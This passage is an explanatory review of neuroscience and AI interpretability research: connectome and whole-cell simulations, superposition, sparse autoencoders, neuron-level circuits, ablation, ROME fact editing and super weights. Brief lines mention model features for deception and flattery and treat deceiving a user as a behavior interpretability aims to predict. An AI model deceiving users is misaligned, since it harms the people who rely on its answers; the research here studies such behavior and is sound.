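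One reason is that nerve cells also release molecules that drift to cells they do not touch. When Randi and colleagues activated a cell called RID, three types of cell responded that, according to the wiring, should not have. In mutant worms that cannot release these molecules normally, the responses shrank or disappeared. The researchers found 53 pairs of cells that seem to communicate only this way. The wiring predicted responses somewhat better in the mutants, but still poorly, so the drifting molecules explain only part of the mismatch.

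Some of the rest may come from the simulation, which had to assume how quickly and strongly cells respond. The worms were also unusual, because the researchers held them still during the recordings and the genetic changes that made the experiment possible had slowed their crawling to about a seventh of the usual speed. Even so, the measured responses predicted which cells are active together in unstimulated worms better than the wiring did. Models built from the wiring can still leave out the drifting molecules, as the one in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) does.

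A very simple model of the fruit fly brain did much better. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated more than 125,000 nerve cells with about 50 million connections. Every cell follows the same rule. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts, and each incoming signal raises or lowers it, depending on which chemical the sending cell probably uses. The size of the change depends on the number of connections from the sending cell. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the cell fires and resets. The researchers adjusted only one number, the strength per connection.

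The model was used to predict which cells take part in extending the proboscis to feed and in grooming the antennae. The exact wiring mattered. Activating the sugar-sensing cells always triggered a key feeding cell in the model with the real wiring, but did so in only one of 100 versions with shuffled connection strengths.

Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check by experiment, 91% were correct. That figure includes a screen of 106 cell types, most of which do not move the proboscis. Without the screen, it falls to 84%. The model's predictions in the screen were about 95% correct, but predicting "no movement" for every cell type would have been 87% correct. The positive predictions are more impressive. Of the 11 cell types predicted to move the proboscis, 10 did, compared with 14 of all 106.

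Some correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that one group of taste cells attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that activating these cells would suppress feeding, but not when the fly tasted strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both. The model also correctly predicted that one group of touch-sensitive cells would barely activate a grooming cell despite having 78 direct connections to it. This is probably because the touch cells also activate other cells that inhibit the grooming cell.

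Most of the errors had identifiable causes. All cells in the model are silent until activated, so it cannot show what happens when one cell stops another from continually suppressing a third. It also leaves out slower chemical signals. One cell type that the model wrongly classed as unimportant for feeding seems to depend on such signals.

These studies tested different things, so they don't show that wiring is enough for flies but not for worms. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about short routes from sensation to movement, and they warn that their model's exact firing rates are probably wrong. Randi and colleagues compared the sizes of responses across most of the worm's head, which is a much harder test.

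### Many settings, one rhythm

The same wiring can also work with very different settings. A small group of nerve cells controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters, and some of these cells fire in a fixed order that repeats about once a second. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit, reduced to three model cells. The versions had the same wiring but differed in connection strengths and in the cells' electrical properties. About 450,000 of them, or 2%, produced a rhythm within the range measured in real animals, and these settings varied widely among them.

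Predicting the effect of a change from an animal's normal behavior is risky, because animals that behave alike can differ internally. Suppose a rhythm depends only on the strength of a connection multiplied by the sensitivity of the receiving cell, and the normal rhythm requires a product of 4. One animal has a strength of 1 and a sensitivity of 4, and another has the reverse, so their rhythms are the same. A drug that adds 1 to the strength raises the first animal's product to 8 but the second's to only 5. Averaging the two animals' values doesn't help, because a strength and a sensitivity of 2.5 each give a product of 6.25 instead of 4.

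Sloppy models of cells have the same problem, but neural networks do not, because developers can read the parameter values of the copy they want to change.

### Simulating a whole cell

The most ambitious tests try to reproduce everything that happens in a cell. In 2012 Markus Covert's group at Stanford simulated *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasitic bacterium with only 525 genes. According to *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, the program divided the cell's work into 28 processes and used 1,900 parameters from more than 900 publications. *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* reports that 128 simulated cells matched measurements of growth, chemical composition and gene activity.

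Covert told Ed Yong, in *Will we ever… decipher everything about a life form*, that about half of the model came from experiments on other bacteria and that the genome alone could not have been predictive. The model's predictions of which genes the bacterium needs to survive were right 79% of the time, but guessing "essential" every time would do about as well, because about 370 of the bacterium's 476 protein-coding genes are essential.

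Biologists at the J. Craig Venter Institute tried to build a cell with no unnecessary genes. Hutchison and colleagues reported in 2016 that their first design, based largely on existing knowledge of what genes do, did not produce a living cell. They then disrupted genes throughout a related bacterium to find which ones it could lose. The resulting cell, JCVI-syn3.0, has 438 genes for proteins and 35 for RNA, compared with 901 genes in the version they started from.

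*Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that 149 of the genes in the minimal cell JCVI-syn3.0, or about 31%, had no known specific function when the cell was first published. For 79 of those, even the broad category was unknown. The number has since fallen, but the functions of about 15% of the protein-coding genes were still unknown when Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues began the study reported in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (2026). They proposed functions for about a quarter of these by comparing the proteins' sequences and predicted shapes with those of known proteins. Laboratory experiments have yet to confirm most of these proposals.

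Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated the full life cycle of a slightly larger version, JCVI-syn3A, in three dimensions as it copied its DNA, made proteins, grew and divided. University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* reports that each 105-minute cycle took six days to compute, and that the simulated cycle's length was on average within two minutes of the real one. But the researchers had repeatedly refined the simulation against experiments, so this close match is not entirely a test on new data.

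The simulation also needed an artificial force to pull the two copies of the chromosome apart. Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten (2026), in *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, replaced that force with a model of proteins that gather DNA into loops. They varied the number of protein complexes (N), the speed at which each moves along the DNA (v) and the time it stays attached (τ). The outcome depended mainly on a single combination:

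loop coverage = N × v × τ / L

Here L is the length of the chromosome, about 543,000 letters. With 35 complexes that each move 200 letters per second for 100 seconds, the coverage is about 1.3. The copies generally separated if the coverage was above 1, although this combination was one of two exceptions among the 27 tested. Coverage is therefore a good predictor of separation, without a full simulation. But the new model needs an artificial step of its own, in which the DNA temporarily swells to three times its normal width to keep it from packing too tightly. Maytin and colleagues acknowledge that this step may compensate for missing physics.

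The genes of unknown function are a bigger limitation. The simulation can make their proteins, but it cannot include what those proteins do, because nobody knows. Deleting one of these genes would therefore probably do little harm in the simulation, whereas the real cell might die or grow much more slowly. A simulation can closely match a cell's normal life and still wrongly predict the effects of changing the cell.

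### What was missing in each case

| System | What the researchers had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor | All connections, the behavior of every transistor and a record of all activity | A description in terms of larger working units, such as adders |
| Worm | The wiring | Chemical signals outside the wiring, and reliable strengths for the connections |
| Fly | The wiring and the probable signalling chemical of each cell | Very little for simple reflexes; resting activity and slower chemical signals for some cells |
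| Crab and lobster stomach circuit | The wiring | The settings that determine the dynamics |
| Simulated bacteria | The full genome | Many reaction rates, some of the physics and the functions of some genes |

Better measurements could fill most of these gaps for the animals and bacteria. More data would not have helped with the microprocessor, because the simulation already contained everything. Jonas and Kording could learn the effect of any change by running the simulation with that change, just as the developers of a neural network can by running the network. But their methods did not produce a shorter description that would also apply to another game.

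Engineers designed the microprocessor around units such as adders, and Jonas and Kording point out that someone who knew to look for adders could have searched for them. Nobody designed the internal organization of a trained neural network in that way, so researchers have to find out whether it has comparable units.

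## How widely computation is spread inside neural networks

### From distributed representations to superposition

The simplest candidate for such a unit is the single neuron, but researchers have known since the 1980s that a network can spread a concept over several neurons. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. The network received a name and a relationship, such as "father" or "aunt", and had to identify the relative. It had only six neurons to represent the 24 people, so each person became a pattern across all six. Barez and colleagues count this among the early attempts to find out what networks learn. Nobody had programmed categories into the network, but one neuron mainly separated the English from the Italians, and others tracked a person's generation or branch of the family, so people could still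 interpret the distributed representation.

Larger networks looked much less orderly. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic, and superposition became the standard explanation for them.

A small case shows how three features can share two neurons. Each feature gets a direction in the plane, at 120 degrees to the other two:

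A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2)

The first number is what the feature adds to the first neuron's activation, and the second is what it adds to the second neuron's. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's two numbers, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only A is active, the activations are (1, 0). The totals are 1 for A and −½ for each of the others, so the later layer reads A correctly and ignores B and C. Trouble starts when several features are active at once:

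| Active features | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If three features are each independently active 1% of the time, overlaps cause interference in only about 1% of the cases in which any feature is active, compared with 57% if each is active half the time. Superposition therefore works well for rare features. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training tiny networks, which overlapped their features when those were rare and often arranged them in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for vastly more nearly perpendicular directions, which barely interfere with one another.

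Both neurons in the example are polysemantic, but neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For instance, two neurons can represent two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron then responds to both features, but the readings never interfere because the directions are perpendicular.

### What sparse autoencoders found

If superposition is the problem, the remedy is to recover the hidden directions from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this in two steps. It first turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from them:

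f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂f + b

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b and c are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, with its length fixed at 1. Training adjusts all these numbers over many millions of examples to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalizes active features. The researcher sets λ by hand, and a larger value gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. The loss does not measure whether a feature is meaningful, but researchers hope that the directions that best reconstruct the activations with few active features will also be the ones the network uses.

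In 2023 Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A blinded human rater found the features far easier to interpret than the neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Other features responded to flattery, deception and security flaws in code.

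Before these results, it was unclear whether anyone could extract recognizable concepts from a commercial language model without specifying the concepts first.

### What the dictionaries leave out

Templeton and colleagues' SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The unexplained part affects the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature SAE, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

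Larger dictionaries bring only gradual improvement. About 65% of the features in the 34-million dictionary never became active. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Engels and colleagues reported in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that large SAEs mostly fail on the same passages as small ones, which suggests that part of the error comes from structure the method cannot represent at any size.

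The features also depend partly on the training run, whereas a gene's sequence is the same whichever laboratory reads it. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and changed only the random starting values. When each SAE had about 131,000 features, only 30% of them appeared in both runs.

Dictionary size also affects the units. In the 2023 study, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, one of which responded specifically to base64 that encoded ordinary text. This effect, called feature splitting, may be harmless, like the extra detail on a larger-scale map, but it means that any count of a model's features depends on the chosen dictionary size.

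Absorption is worse for anyone who wants to predict the effect of a change. Chanin and colleagues found features that appeared to stand for a word's first letter but did not activate on some words that start with that letter. This follows from the training loss. Suppose the word "short" activates two perpendicular directions with strength 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. Two separate features add 2λ to the loss. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same activations with strength √2 and adds about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors a "short" feature that has absorbed the letter, and the "starts with S" feature stays off for that word. A researcher who switched off the "starts with S" feature to remove information about the letter would leave that information in place for "short".

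A feature can be recognizable without reflecting anything the network learned. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent "responses" because they had run too many statistical tests without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect similar cases from AI, including SAEs that yield plausible features when trained on networks with random weights. These features may still match real patterns in the text, because a random network passes along information about which word it has received and an SAE can recover patterns from that. But a convincing label is then no evidence that the network uses the feature. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report its uncertainty, as statisticians do with estimates.

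### Tracing one answer

Attribution graphs attempt to show the steps a model takes from a question to an answer, which a list of features does not explain. Lindsey and colleagues introduced them in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) and a companion paper on methods. They first train a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. It uses the input to a layer of neurons to predict what those neurons will contribute to that layer and later ones, rather than rebuilding the layer's activations. Its features can then stand in for the neurons.

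The researchers run the model on one prompt and record the attention pattern and the remaining error, neither of which the transcoder explains. They hold both fixed and freeze the other nonlinear steps, which makes the effect of each feature on the next a simple multiplication. They can then calculate how much every active feature contributed to every later one and to the answer. They delete the weak links, group similar features by hand, and check the result by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

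In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method showed that when the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for a possible last word, "rabbit", were active before the line began. Suppressing them made the model write a line that ended in a different rhyme. The graph had therefore identified a plan before it was visible in the output.

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they had captured just a small part of the mechanism. Because the method holds attention fixed, it cannot explain why the model drew on one earlier word and not another, which is sometimes the main thing to explain. Each graph also describes a single prompt. The one-quarter figure measures how often researchers found an explanation, and is little evidence of how often such an explanation would predict the model's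 behavior on the next prompt. Lindsey later wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's team had shifted from full decomposition toward nearer-term safety work.

### The return to neurons

These methods all rest on the belief that individual neurons are unreadable, which several groups challenged in 2026. In a transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots, each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to a running total that later layers read. Earlier studies had examined these contributions after the layer summed them, which mixed the neurons together. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argued that these studies should have used the neurons' own activations, which produced circuits about 100 times smaller.

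The main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "does" to "do". Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's contribution to that preference, kept the neurons with the highest estimates (the circuit) and set the rest to their average activations. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages. With a better method of estimating contributions, about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the preference, and setting those neurons to their averages removed almost all of it. SAE features gave circuits of similar size, but an SAE also has to be trained and adds its own reconstruction error.

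Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas question with neurons in place of transcoder features. Their program selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in another company's model, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the top answer as expected, but changing the "state" group did not. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

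That is good evidence that some neurons have stable, recognizable functions, but weaker evidence that people can interpret whole circuits. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. It has even more connections between neurons, and they needed about 100,000 of these to keep over 80% of the verb preference.

The strongest claims came from Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish the older view. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Goodfire published in October 2026, argues that he and others misread the classic examples. In 2019 he and Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. He now points out that no later neuron reads that combination.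 He thinks the famous cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review.

Cammarata blames InceptionV1's messy final layers on flaws in its architecture. When he retrained the network with modern improvements, keeping its size and data the same, he judged 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, where he had once found almost none. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. Superposition predicts that they would pack in more unrelated concepts instead. His account of the architecture fits an older result from *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*,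 which found neurons to be a poor basis for describing AlexNet, an image network that predates InceptionV1.

Cammarata's best-known figure for language models comes from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation as separate "poles". In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many apparent oddities grew out of one idea. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" during training and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

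The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata says the number changes with how far researchers look into weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which one rater might call a single theme and another might call three. An inventive enough rater could also find a link between almost any two things. Testing whether a description predicts what the neuron does would settle the matter better than a rating.

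In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, since random text rarely resembles the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion word pieces. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

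*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an independent study from a fellowship program at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by examining neurons' outputs instead of the inputs that activate them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A description of this neuron based on its inputs looks incoherent because they have nothing in common, but its output is the same each time. Part 2 reports that neurons can steer models about as well as trained methods.

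### Why readable parts are not enough

Even if Cammarata's figure is right, prediction could still be difficult. One reason is that a component with one clear function can contribute to many behaviors, as many of the microprocessor's transistors did. The "John" neuron's function is easy to state, but switching it off to weaken the model's knowledge of password cracking may also affect its answers about the Bible.

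Numbers are the other reason. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialized parts of their model, with a rise of only 2.9% in its loss, the usual measure of prediction error. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the same 2.9% as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each word piece. In ordinary "dense" models, which use all their neurons on every input, the required share fell as models grew, but the required number rose:

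| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per word piece | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3 the share dropped from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons that someone would have to follow rose twentyfold. inneratom-ai also re-examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Goodfire tested. Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons when the count includes those that are always in use. When all the active neurons are ranked together, 12% of them are enough to stay within the 2.9% limit.

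These counts measure how many neurons it takes to preserve all of a model's predictions on ordinary text, including those that depend on grammar, spelling and knowledge of the subject. They do not show that any particular behavior needs hundreds of thousands of neurons. Verb agreement needed about 200 neurons. A complex behavior such as deceiving a user presumably needs a number somewhere between the two, but nobody knows where.

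Whether a large number of neurons prevents prediction depends on whether the errors in their descriptions cancel out. Suppose 10,000 neurons contribute equally to a behavior and each description gets its neuron's contribution wrong by 27%. If the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, they mostly cancel, and the total is off by about 0.3%. If the descriptions all miss the same thing, the total is off by the full 27%. A shared error is plausible because one AI system writes the descriptions from one collection of text. Errors in early layers can also change which later neurons become active, so adding up separate contributions may not be enough to predict the behavior.

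Critics of Cammarata's essay raised related objections. *Media Monitor* reports that Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who studies language models, called the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. But he had written in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the number of success stories in the field was "rising fast". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

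There is no agreed way to measure a percentage of understanding, so Hilton's figure is best read as a judgment. It is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a person can know what most of the words in a language mean without having read any of its books. The objection that Cammarata offers only a hunch became weaker in November, when Goodfire and the Anthropic fellows published their experiments. Potts's other point still stands, because neither group has shown that knowing the parts makes a model's overall behavior predictable. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

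Another reply is that a description that works on ordinary text could fail in unfamiliar situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that the field set out to explain and anticipate harmful behavior in those situations. For example, a neuron that seems to respond to Colorado might also respond to something so rare that it never appears among the examples. Goodfire's agents can write new text that strongly activates a neuron, which is some evidence against this worry. It shows that the neuron's known role extends to new cases, but it doesn't rule out an unknown role.

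### Factual recall

Factual recall is a hard case because it may have no simpler explanation. A network that has learned to match parentheses can apply one rule to any number of new strings, but knowing that Michael Jordan played basketball doesn't help a network work out which sport Babe Ruth played.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes played baseball, basketball or American football. The model cannot rely on single words, since many people are called Michael and many are called Jordan. The team's best account is that attention in the early layers combines the parts of the name. Several layers of neurons then turn the full name into a representation of the person, from which a simple linear calculation can extract the sport.

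The researchers could read the fact once the model had retrieved it, but could not work out how the neurons retrieved it. They found no single layer or small set of neurons responsible. They concluded that it may be best to treat these layers as a lookup table and study only their output.

A network can look up a fact correctly even if no single neuron identifies the answer reliably. Suppose that 1,000 neurons each vote for one of two sports, and that each is right for 55% of athletes, independently of the others. The right sport wins by 100 votes on average, and chance typically moves the margin by about 32 votes, so the majority is right for about 99.9% of athletes. Removing any one neuron almost never changes an answer. Polygenic scores combine many weak signals in much the same way.

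There is also a limit on how short an explanation can be. If names give no hint of the sport, listing which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays takes about 2,400 bits, and no description can do it in fewer. Google DeepMind's team made the related point that in pure memorization, the task itself restricts what kinds of explanation are possible. An investigator who finds no simple mechanism in such a case may not have missed anything.

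Shone and Dunlap are more optimistic. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They therefore describe facts as distributed but readable, much like Hinton's family trees. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons contribute to the answer, while the DeepMind team wanted to know how a name activates the right neurons. Someone could recognize what every neuron contributes to the answer "basketball" and still be unable to predict, without running the model, whether it will give the right sport for an athlete who rarely appeared in its training data.

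### Decomposing the weights

SAEs and neuron studies both describe activations. A rival approach divides the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which treats the full set of weights W as a sum of components:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ

Many such sums exist, so the method searches for simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for each input. A component is not needed for an input if researchers can remove it without changing the output for that input.

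In the example of three features in two neurons, the activations contain only two numbers, which all three features share, but the weights keep the three mechanisms separate. The weights that write the features into the neurons form a table with three columns, one for each feature's direction. When only A is active, deleting the columns for B and C does not change the readings, so each column can be its own component. Braun and colleagues' method recovered the correct components in toy networks of this kind, including one with five features in two dimensions.

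Their method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a version that needs less computation and estimates how necessary each component is for each input. During training, it removes random amounts of the components that seem unnecessary and checks that the output stays the same. This guards against a weakness of activation dictionaries, because removing a component that only seems unnecessary produces an error. The 2025 tests used small networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, so they could check the answers, but the tests did not show whether the method would find anything recognizable in a large language model.

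Components that add up to the original weights leave less room for an unexplained remainder than a sparse autoencoder does, but there may still be many of them. If a network has memorized the sports of 1,500 athletes, and no rule connects names to sports, even a perfect decomposition might need a separate component for nearly every name.

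## Removing and rewriting parts of a network

To find out which parts of a network a behavior depends on, researchers change a part while the network runs and see what happens to the output. Even an accurate description of the parts does not show this dependence.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means switching off part of a network. A researcher runs the network on a prompt, runs it again with the part's activation replaced by an uninformative value, and compares the two outputs. The replacement can be zero, the part's average activation, or its activation on an unrelated text. The choice matters because a part may never output zero in normal use, so if the network fails when the part is set to zero, the cause may be the unusual value rather than the missing information.

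Activation patching uses two prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". The researcher saves the activations from the first prompt, then runs the second, replacing one of its activations with the saved one. If the answer changes from Rome to Seattle, the saved activation carried enough information to determine the answer in that context.

Ablation tests whether a behavior needs a part, and patching tests whether the part's activation is enough to produce the behavior when the rest of the network is working. Neither test shows that the part serves only that behavior. Many of the microprocessor's transistors, for example, were needed for all three games.

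*Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a network trained on proteins, describes a stricter test of sufficiency, in which researchers switch off everything except a proposed circuit and check whether the circuit still produces the behavior. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining tests: patching should restore the behavior, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement for the circuit should preserve it, and the results should hold on new examples.

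### Finding a fact and rewriting it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of patching called causal tracing to look for stored facts. They ran GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on each of 1,000 factual prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they saved all the activations. In the second, they added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which made the model likely to get the answer wrong. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the saved activations at one layer and one position in the text.

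On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 activations at the end of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came from the layers of neurons, which recovered up to 6.6 points by themselves, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues concluded that neurons in the middle layers work like a lookup table that takes in a subject and outputs facts about it. To test this, they built an editor called ROME. It treats one table of weights, W, as a memory that turns a key k (the activations for a subject) into a value Wk, which later layers read. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the weights so that the Space Needle's key k\* produces that value:

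W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The formula uses the matrix C, which summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, to disturb other keys as little as possible. On a standard set of 10,000 questions, the edited model gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time, up from 22.2% before editing.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing where a model stores a fact barely helped predict how well an edit to that fact would work. The study tested whether edits work best where tracing locates a fact, as they should if the fact is stored there. It traced 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, and tried to rewrite each one with ROME at nine different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding each fact's tracing result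 raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to rewrite.

This partly reflects how easy the task was. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation in success for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They also designed a version of the task to match tracing closely, in which the edit had to recover the true answer from a noisy subject. Tracing results were somewhat related to success on that version, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better.

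Later layers receive only the running total of earlier layers' outputs, so a strong enough change in one layer can probably outweigh the others' contributions. Meng and colleagues guessed that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control an answer, but not that the fact was stored there. The old fact may remain elsewhere in the weights.

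Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used it to select layers 3–10 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, and also compared eight possible ranges directly by editing the same 1,000 facts in each. The direct comparison is the safer method given Hase's result.

### Networks that make up for a missing part

Ablation can make an important part look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when they remove the layer and let the rest of the network respond.

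For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller, although it should be at least as large because later layers also lose the information they would have received. When the researchers removed one attention layer, a later one often contributed more. Some late layers of neurons that normally reduce the leading answer's score also reduced it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had these backups even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches parts off during training and that earlier researchers had suspected was the cause.

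Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. They found such repair in several families of models on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete, and it varied too much from word to word to be described by a single percentage. Sometimes the score rose after they removed a helpful head.

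Some of the repair, possibly 30%, happens without any backup part. Before producing a word, the network rescales its running total to a standard size. Removing a head usually shrinks the total, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the right word's score is 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the rescaling is 2% stronger without the head. The new score is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, a loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output also contribute to the repair, but they differ from prompt to prompt.

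Organisms that compensate for a lost gene do so by changing the activity of other genes. When a network compensates for a removed part, it does so within a single run and with the same weights, so researchers can record exactly which later parts responded.

### Single weights that ruin a model

A network cannot always compensate for the loss of a single weight. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that removing one weight out of billions can leave a model unable to write coherent text. Apple's *The “Super Weight”* shows Llama-7B completing a sentence sensibly with this weight and producing gibberish without it.

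Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They measured perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that a model is as unsure of the next word piece as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options. Removing the super weights that Yu and colleagues had identified raised the perplexity of OLMo-7B, an open model, from about 10 to 42,000. Four other models also collapsed.

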